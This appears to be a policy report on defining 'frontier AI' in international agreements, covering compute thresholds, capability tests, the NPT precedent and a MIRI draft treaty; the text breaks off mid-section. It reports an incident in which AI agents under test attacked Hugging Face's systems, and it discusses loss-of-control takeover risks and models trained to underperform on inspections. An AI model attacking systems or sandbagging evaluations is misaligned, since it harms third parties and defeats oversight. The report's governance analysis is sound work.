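# Absolute and relative definitions of "frontier" AI in international agreements

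## Why "frontier AI" is harder to define than a nuclear weapon

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the moment, which can write software, work through scientific problems and operate a computer. Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit it, mostly because they fear catastrophic misuse or the loss of human control over AI systems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model as its working case. Other proposals borrow more directly from nuclear arms control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under this agreement, states without a certified system of AI regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

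An agreement in which a state promises not to build or acquire something has to describe that thing, which this report calls the forgone object. A state that makes the promise is a restrained state, and a leading state that the agreement leaves free to keep advancing is an exempt leader. Nuclear diplomats have had a fairly easy time describing their forgone object. Frontier AI is harder to describe because the frontier moves as the technology advances.

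### The nuclear bargain

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text of the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make them. Under Article II, the remaining parties promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III they accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article IV preserves every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and know-how for it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race.

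The eleven articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not define a nuclear weapon. The drafters added "or other nuclear explosive devices", which covers devices that a state says it wants for peaceful uses, such as digging a harbour. Otherwise, they seem to have relied on physics. A nuclear explosion is a distinct kind of event, and a device either can produce one or cannot. Although some cases are awkward, such as a state that holds all the parts but has not assembled them, the boundary does not change from one decade to the next.

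What counts as a nuclear weapon under the NPT also does not change when the United States or Russia adds to its arsenal. The Hiroshima bomb of 1945 released roughly a thousandth of the energy of the largest American test, in 1954, but it was still a nuclear weapon. A state that built a copy of it this year would violate Article II just as clearly as a state that built a modern warhead.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also fixes which states are exempt from its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet the test (the United States, the Soviet Union and now Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and no other state ever can because the date has passed. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. When the parties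 reviewed the treaty's duration after 25 years and extended it indefinitely, they left both the regulated object and the cutoff date unchanged.

### A definition with "today" in it

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that frontier AI has no agreed definition. Some of the definitions it lists are based on performance relative to the best models, others on dangerous capabilities, and others on the computing power used in training. It also lists the view that the term is hype.

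The best-known definition of "frontier AI" comes from the British government, which hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, quotes it as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit adopted nearly the same wording.

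The definition depends on what "today's" means. If it refers to the day of signature, the definition sets a fixed level, roughly that of the models behind ChatGPT in late 2023, and any model that ever reaches that level counts as frontier AI. If it refers to the day on which somebody applies the definition, the level rises with each new release, and the models of 2023 stopped qualifying long ago. This ambiguity does little harm in a summit paper, but in a treaty the choice of reading would determine which states were in breach.

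Sexton (2026) uses a relative definition in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way. He defines frontier models as the most advanced "at a given time" and lists seven as of May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Belfield's definition is also relative but is based on size. Models count as frontier if they are the largest yet by training compute and may also pose serious risks to national security.

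Belfield still draws on the nuclear precedent because training at the frontier takes enormous, visible and expensive data centres, and the chips come from very few suppliers. He reports that each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He concedes that significant algorithmic improvements, or better ways to spread training across many sites, would make his proposals much less compelling. It is therefore important to know how far improved algorithms have already weakened the link between size and capability.

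### Compute, efficiency and diffusion

To train an AI model, a developer runs data through it and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its output improves. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or *FLOP*. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, is the speedometer reading. According to Belfield, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, which is ten thousand times as much, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

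Regulators like this number because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can verify it afterwards. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls it the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, but an imperfect proxy for risk. Regulators also need a rule for what to count. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase on general data. The EU's AI Act also counts later steps that enhance a model before release, such as fine-tuning on specialised data. The difference can matter, because many such enhancements improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase would.

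*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures its rise both as the drop in compute needed to reach a fixed capability and as the gain in capability from a fixed amount of compute. If a new training method lets a developer match last year's model with half the compute, efficiency has doubled.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If methods have become four times as efficient since 2023, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 terms. That is nearly twice GPT-4's, although the raw count is less than half of GPT-4's. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) splits the growth of effective compute into growth in effective parameters and growth in effective data. Training a language model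 takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The paper estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months. This explains why Finke does not expect a cap on training compute to stop progress, since developers would go on improving their models while staying under the cap.

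An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. GPT-4 is not open-weight because OpenAI did not publish its weights. Once people have copies of a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the leading developers to many others. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) illustrates this with an imaginary "Capability X". The developer with the largest budget reaches it first. As efficiency improves, a developer with a moderate budget can also train a model with Capability X (the paper calls this the access effect), while the large developer uses the same improvement to move further ahead (the performance effect). The *catch-up lag* is the time between the first system with a capability and that capability's wide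 availability. It seems to vary with the capability. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI models, found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in general performance in the first part of 2026. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months.

### GPT-4 from leader to also-ran

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its training compute. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and the length of the training run, and marks the figure as low-precision. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for roughly a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes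 of leader since then, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

Other developers also caught up in training compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and it estimated that 14 of them used more compute than GPT-4. Models that outperformed GPT-4 with much less compute are a harder problem for treaty drafters.

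| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scores twenty points higher. The margins of error are wide, but GPT-4's range ends at 134, and the range for gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of the open models, starts at 135.

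Even a small model can match the GPT-4 of 2023. Epoch AI also looked at models that can run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. One of them, Google's Gemma 2 27B of June 2024, scored 36 on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 31 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It also placed slightly higher on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between rival answers. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the real gap in usefulness may have closed somewhat later, but it has closed by now. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, showed Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index. Neither model existed when Sexton drew up his list in May.

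AI capabilities can go from state of the art to freely available within a few years, which has not happened with any nuclear weapon. A promise made in March 2023 to forgo "models like GPT-4" would by 2026 have covered free software that runs on a home computer, while a promise to forgo "the most advanced models" would have covered GPT-4 at first and far more powerful models later.

### Three ways to write the clause

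An *absolute definition* describes frontier AI by a fixed level of capability or training compute, whatever others have built. Most drafts of actual limits take this form, with a figure in FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, prohibits further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. A clause in the style of the NPT's Article II might read:

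> *Illustration, absolute:* Each restrained State undertakes not to develop or otherwise acquire any AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The compute threshold is open to dispute. Among the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four set an absolute ceiling on training compute, and the ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Two of the four would have forbidden GPT-4.

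A *relative definition* goes by distance from, or rank against, the leading system at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws the line at models "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a close cousin, under which a frontier model outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Both serve to decide which models deserve special attention from auditors or developers, so turning them into a prohibition is a bigger step than it looks. As a treaty clause:

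> *Example of a relative definition:* Each restrained State undertakes not to develop or otherwise acquire any AI model that equals or exceeds the best model of twelve months earlier on the agreed tests.

If the agreed test had been Epoch AI's index, this clause would have kept GPT-4 off limits until about March 2025, a year after Claude 3 Opus overtook it.

A *mixed definition* joins a fixed figure to a rule for revising, rebutting or replacing it. The EU's AI Act works this way. Above 10²⁵ FLOP the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, and the European Commission can move the figure up or down. An international version might be:

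> *Illustration, mixed:* Each restrained State undertakes not to develop or otherwise acquire any AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or such other amount as the Parties may set at each annual review.

Anyone choosing among these clauses faces three questions that the drafters of the NPT could largely leave aside. What will the words cover in five or ten years, as the frontier advances? Should a state still have to forgo a capability that everyone else can download? And what does the bargain leave the restrained states with when the forbidden technology and the useful one, which Article IV assumes can be separated, are the same kind of software?

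## The case for an absolute definition

Supporters of an absolute definition usually start with the harm a model can do. Suppose a model can coach someone with a biology degree through making a dangerous pathogen. The damage that person can do depends on the model's help and on how well everyone else can detect and treat the disease, not on whether the leading laboratory is six months or six years ahead of that model. The older model still gives the same help after the leader releases a far better one. Supporters conclude that an agreement should identify the level at which the danger begins, set it as the limit and keep states below it.

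The same reasoning covers AI systems that attack computer networks or escape human control. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats the attack as a warning. He thinks a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could have caused catastrophic damage. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The danger he describes depends on how capable the agents are, and would be the same if their developer ranked fifth in the world.

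The most uncompromising version of this case is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would plausibly lead to human extinction if somebody built it before anyone knew how to control it, so even one violation anywhere would be too many. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but left everyone else free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On those estimates, a promise to stay a year behind the leader would delay the dangerous model by only a year.

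A fixed line can also bind the leaders. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China accept the same ceiling as everyone else. A relative definition requires a leader for the others to trail, and the others must know how capable the leading system is. Leading companies do not always release their best models. If the leader hid a model, the twelve-month clause sketched earlier would limit the restrained states more tightly than the parties intended, because the known frontier would be lower than the real one. A fixed line avoids this problem because the agreement itself states the limit.

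Arms control treaties have used fixed numerical limits for a century. The MIRI team points to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A specific number avoids disputes about what a vaguer phrase means. Some treaties have also set limits below what the parties already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required the signatories to scrap dozens of them, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads. A ceiling on AI that some existing models already exceed would therefore have precedent.

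### A line in training compute

The best-known early attempt to set a fixed limit on AI used an existing model as the threshold instead of a number. In March 2023, an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, while Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not. Critics including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who work on AI ethics, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future threats and ignored existing misuse.

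The letter's threshold, "more powerful" than GPT-4, was absolute because GPT-4 does not change, although GPT-4 was the leading system at the time and a relative definition would have covered much the same models at first. The threshold would have been awkward to enforce. GPT-4's training compute was unpublished, so a rival could not be sure whether its own next training run was larger. "More powerful" might also mean either a larger training run or better results. In 2023 the two mostly went together, but open-weight models now outperform GPT-4 with about a quarter of its compute, so they are more powerful by results but not by the size of the training run.

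The MIRI draft relies in practice on numerical training limits, measured in FLOP. Its Article II also defines artificial superintelligence by capability, as any AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is absolute, but inspectors could not use it, because showing that a model met it would mean destroying humanity. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who trains an AI beyond its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

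| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, on-site approval, monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit for measuring computing power. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, and the draft lets people keep clusters up to that size outside the inspection system. This limit is meant to keep hobbyists from entering the monitored range by accident, while ensuring that a cheat with a legal cluster would need two years to reach the main ceiling. The ceiling on upgrading old models seems to offer less protection, because the same cluster could reach it in about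 ten weeks. Both times assume chips that work at 8-bit precision and spend half their time on useful calculation, which the MIRI team calls realistic but optimistic.

Much of the rest of Article II closes loopholes in how operations are counted. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and less precise operations use less computing capacity, so a developer might try to lower its total by changing the format. The draft counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A run of 10²⁴ operations in an 8-bit format therefore counts in full, although the draft's measure of chip capacity treats an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. "Training run" covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Prompting, which does not change the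 parameters, does not count as a method of making frontier models.

Older models have a separate rule because many of their weights are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI team thinks a treaty can at least stop people from making large improvements to these models.

To train a model in the monitored band, a developer must first hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. The draft's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, can demand saved copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. It can also authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.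 Capability therefore matters below the ceiling, where inspectors have a model to examine.

#### Why count operations at all

The MIRI team says it would prefer to limit what models can do. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer knows roughly how many operations the training run will use. The team also wants to prevent dangerous models from being created, because once a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, the parties have to police its use as well as its training, which requires far more intrusive inspection.

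Compute is also easier to observe from outside a laboratory than ideas are, for the reasons Belfield gave, and Just Security calls it "the most physical" lever for democratic control over AI. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, and requires inspectors to follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The draft predicts that a data centre of 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and that one of 10,000 probably would be too. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and predicts real difficulty below 100.

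On the draft's own assumptions, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, and 100 would do it in about four months. A run the size of GPT-4's would take the same 1,000 chips about eight months. A lower ceiling therefore weakens the argument that outsiders can check it. The draft also includes other tools, such as sales records, interviews with technicians and rewards for whistleblowers, which may well be enough in an open society. But in a state that wanted to cheat, the police who should be looking for the chips could be hiding them. For that case, the draft relies on foreign intelligence and challenge inspections, which one party can demand of another.

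The number itself is also somewhat arbitrary. The MIRI team admits that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and it calls its figures guesses that need further study. It chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it expects models below that size to be safe with 2025 methods, and because the gap leaves some room for methods to improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ceiling would thus have blocked another training run of that size, even though thousands of people were already using DeepSeek-V3 without catastrophe. A cautious limit set without knowing where the danger begins may rule out harmless models, and states that doubt the danger is near will see this as a serious drawback.

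#### Who can move the number

A treaty that sets a fixed figure can also provide for changing it. Under Article III of the MIRI draft, the Director-General, who heads the inspectorate, proposes changes to the thresholds, and an Executive Council oversees these changes. The Council initially has two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. When inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

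MIRI cites an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2. If another advance of that size appeared, the Director-General could immediately cut the ceiling to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which would hold capability roughly where it was. Thirty days later, either the United States or China could let the old ceiling return. Other states would have no vote unless the two members had brought them onto the Council.

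The MIRI draft comes close to a mixed definition because it includes a rule for revising its threshold. It differs in that revisions are meant to keep the threshold at the same level of danger, which mostly means lowering it as methods improve. The procedure does not consider how far ahead the leading laboratory is.

#### Better algorithms

Rising algorithmic efficiency is the main threat to any ceiling on compute. The MIRI team assumes that efficiency triples each year, close to the rate already described. If the ceiling stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest legal training run three years after signature would have 27 times the effective compute of one at signature. If the inspectorate instead lowered the ceiling to cancel out the improvement, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 10²² FLOP after a little over four years, an amount sixteen chips could perform in a week.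 The team expects that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on this trend. It doubts that anyone could monitor them all and thinks it would be wrong to try.

Its solution is to ban the research. Article VIII restricts work that advances AI towards superintelligence or that would undermine verification, and the whitelist keeps unapproved methods out of the monitored band. The drafters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. They would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. They also say they dislike the idea and that restricting research is normally a mistake.

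A compute ceiling probably could not hold for decades without a ban like this, so the ban follows from the draft's logic. But it means that states give up some research as well as large training runs. The size of a training run can be measured, even if parties dispute whether it was 9 × 10²³ or 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Research has no comparable unit, so someone has to decide whether a paper on making small medical models cheaper to train also helps to make large general ones, and it very often will. The draft's clear numerical limit therefore depends on a much vaguer prohibition.

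Since 2024, developers have improved models a good deal by letting them spend more computation on each answer, which happens after training and does not count towards the training total. The MIRI team cites this trend, which began with OpenAI's o-series models, as an early sign that its proposed agreement may rely too heavily on the older way of building AI. In late 2025 it still judged that the agreement would probably suffice if states put it in place soon.

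### A line in capability

If compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, an agreement could define frontier AI by ability instead. Drafters could build on existing work, because several AI companies and government institutes already sort models by dangerous ability. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rulebook, requires extra safeguards as its models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk. Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

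OpenAI has a comparable rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, with a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at that level. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. The label is useful for an agreement because it describes what Astra can do, which won't change if OpenAI builds a better model next year.

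The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, takes a more concrete approach to cyber ability. It uses a simulated network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. This is about as close to a bright line as AI testing gets, since an attacker either reaches the last step or does not. One could build a treaty clause on it:

An agreement could define frontier AI absolutely, by capability, with a clause such as "Each restrained State undertakes not to develop or otherwise acquire any AI model that can complete the entire agreed simulated attack without human help."

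This clause does not depend on FLOP, so a new training method would not create a loophole. A state could use as much compute as it liked on a model for predicting the weather or designing proteins, provided the model could not attack networks.

The premise that the danger stays put deserves a harder look in this case than in the biological one, though. Networks change. Defenders can run capable models too, find the holes and patch them, and an attacker's model that worked in 2026 might get nowhere in 2029. The MIRI team accepts that defence may win in the end for some technologies. Its reply is that there will probably be a period in which models can already attack and the owners of power grids and hospitals have not yet finished patching. For other harms, with biological weapons as its example, it thinks attack may be so cheap and defence so hard that the gap never closes. Both claims seem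 plausible to me-

- though only the second supports a permanent line. If the gap closes after a few years, the limit could reasonably end with it.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes using compute to determine which models must be tested, and capability to determine which can be blocked. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If the tests showed unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block the model's release. Amodei compares this to the way aviation regulators treat aircraft.

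This domestic scheme would need to change before a treaty could use it. The government's power applies to deployment, whereas a restrained state promises not to develop or acquire the model. Blocking deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, before any release.

In his September essay Amodei also explained why he had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023. He wrote that models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His disagreement with the GPT-4 letter is thus partly about where to draw the line. He now wants to gain an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability", which implies that such levels exist. His plan includes placing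 outside evaluators inside the companies, and TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* suggests that these evaluators might review work in progress at checkpoints.

Amodei does not want a ban, however. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might get there first. The November essay instead proposes speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The rule applies to whichever models are at the frontier, so a supporter of absolute definitions can borrow Amodei's account of the dangers but not all of his remedy.

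Other campaigners want limits on conduct. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior staff at big AI companies, called for an international agreement on "red lines" by the end of 2026. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that they wanted governments to build on the companies' voluntary commitments and enforce them. The red lines would cover what AI systems may do and what people may do with them, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. These limits are also absolute, since they do not shift when a better model appears. But a state could keep a very powerful model and still obey a rule about its use, so these red lines do not by themselves define what a restrained state must give up.

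### When the tests disagree

The obvious objection to a capability line is that capability is hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026 METR got three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. A month earlier it had warned that its current tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. If a treaty had set its limit in time horizons, the parties could have read the same evaluation and disagreed about whether OpenAI had exceeded it.

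Defenders of a fixed line can reasonably answer that METR's test has trouble at the top of its scale. An agreement meant to keep restrained states well short of the frontier would set its limit lower, perhaps at tasks of an hour or two, where the test still has plenty of harder tasks to separate one model from another. Defenders can add that a treaty does not need a general score, only a narrower test of whether a model can do certain dangerous things, though a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

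A treaty could also treat a model as above the threshold until its developer shows otherwise. OpenAI followed this rule in August 2026, before it had settled Astra's rating. It said that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet tighter controls. Such a rule makes a vague test workable, but it also forbids some harmless models.

A relative definition based on capability has the same problem. It has to measure the follower and the leader on the same test, and the test is most likely to mismeasure the leader.

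Dishonesty is harder to deal with than noise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and outside tests but cannot see how to write the requirement so that an unwilling company could not game it. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's AI law and keeps another as its own policy. Companies at least risk being exposed by whistleblowers or taken to court. A government that wanted to keep a forbidden model could train it to do badly on the agreed test and restore its abilities afterwards, and inspectors would have only the test result to go on. It would be much harder to hide the 10,000 chips used to train the model.

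## The case for a relative definition

Drafters of a fixed limit have to know in advance where the danger begins, and the MIRI team admitted that its own figure was a guess. Supporters of a relative definition would avoid this guess by restricting the strongest systems of the day, because nobody yet knows what those systems can do.

Older models have a track record. Millions of people have used GPT-4, and researchers have published many of its failures, so a government deciding whether to worry about a copy of it has years of evidence, but none for a model that finished training last week. Partly for this reason, 28 countries and the European Union tied their safety worries to the frontier at the Bletchley Park summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, describes the frontier's capabilities as "not fully understood"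 and therefore hard to predict. *Training Compute Thresholds* sorts models into those above, at and below the current frontier, and ranks those above it as the most important for a regulator to include.

Defences also improve with time. By the time a state a year behind the leader builds a model that is good at finding software flaws, the owners of many of its targets should have patched them. This works only if the lag is long enough for the patching and the leader shares its defensive tools widely. The lag helps much less against biological weapons, where, as the MIRI team argues, defence may never catch up.

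Under a relative definition, the number of models inspectors have to follow also stays small. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast a steady 14 to 16 new models a year trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run, while the number above any fixed compute threshold keeps growing. They warn that governments that underestimate this growth may build too little capacity to enforce their rules, or burden too many developers.

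A relative definition also spares the parties from renegotiating an outdated number. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which *Training Compute Thresholds* placed above the frontier in 2024. The paper left open whether the United States would raise the threshold as the frontier moved. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in April Kumar and Manning reported that two publicly available models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

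### The gap between states

For some governments, the danger of a model depends on how it compares with other models. A state is at a disadvantage if its rival has a stronger system for breaking into networks or planning a battle, even if both systems would look weak in five years. These governments care about their lead over rivals, and a relative definition lets a treaty take that lead into account.

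American export policy used to set relative limits. In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to keep a "relative" advantage in key technologies on a "sliding scale", staying "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. Under such a policy, the level that a rival is allowed to reach rises whenever American companies advance.

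Sullivan then rejected the policy. He argued that computing, biotechnology and clean energy multiply a country's strength in everything else, and that the United States faced a competitor willing to spend almost without limit. He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. As an example of what controls could achieve, he cited Russia, which had resorted to using chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

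Both policies concern the gap between leader and follower, but they call for different definitions. The sliding scale is a relative definition, because the follower may advance as long as it stays two generations behind. To make the lead as large as possible, a government would hold the follower at one level while domestic companies kept advancing, which is what an absolute definition does when the leader is exempt. A government that cares only about its lead might therefore prefer a fixed limit, but it would have trouble finding anyone to sign it. Unlike export controls, an agreement needs the consent of the state it restrains, and a fixed distance is easier to accept than one that grows every year.

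In *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Washington think tank CSIS, complained that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American technology companies. These companies rely on export revenue, and the government was relying on them for future innovations. The same consideration favours a relative definition in an AI agreement, since companies in the leading state could sell a model to restrained states once it had fallen far enough behind the frontier.

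The size of the gap between countries' models also affects what states will accept. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and suggests that the signatories' incentives may be sensitive to this figure. Under the twelve-month clause sketched earlier, a restrained state may not have a model as capable as the best one from a year before. With a seven-month gap, China's best models would breach this clause on the day it signed. China would have to give them up or negotiate a shorter lag that mostly reflected the existing gap.

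Finke also uses the gap to set one detail of his proposal, although its main limit is fixed. He recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could still stay ahead.

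A relative definition puts a leader that wants to slow down at a disadvantage. If the leader stopped for a year, restrained states under the twelve-month clause could build models almost as good as its best one, and it would lose nearly all of its lead. This was a practical concern in 2026, when the heads of the largest American AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

### Four ways to draw a moving line

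#### Distance from the largest training run

Kumar and Manning use the term "frontier-connected thresholds" for limits that follow the largest training run. A treaty version might read:

> *Illustration, largest run:* Each restrained State undertakes not to train any AI model with more than one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date.

The largest run of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit would have been 5 × 10²⁴. Models above that limit accounted for about 90% of the computation in Kumar and Manning's data for that year. A rule like this exempts most developers while covering most of the computation.

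However, the limit depends on a single model. In 2022 the largest run accounted for 15% of the year's training compute in the same data, and in 2020 GPT-3 accounted for 46%. The largest run can be slightly or far ahead of the others, and the limit moves with it. If an American company used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on one run, every restrained state would be allowed the next day to train a model with as much compute as Gemini Ultra, even if the American run had produced nothing useful.

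Training compute has also become a worse guide to ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that can go wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperforms GPT-4 but would have fallen below the 2023 compute limit.

#### A place in the ranking

A rule can also count from the top:

A ranking-based provision might read, "Each restrained State undertakes not to train any AI model that would rank, on completion, among the ten models with the most training compute."

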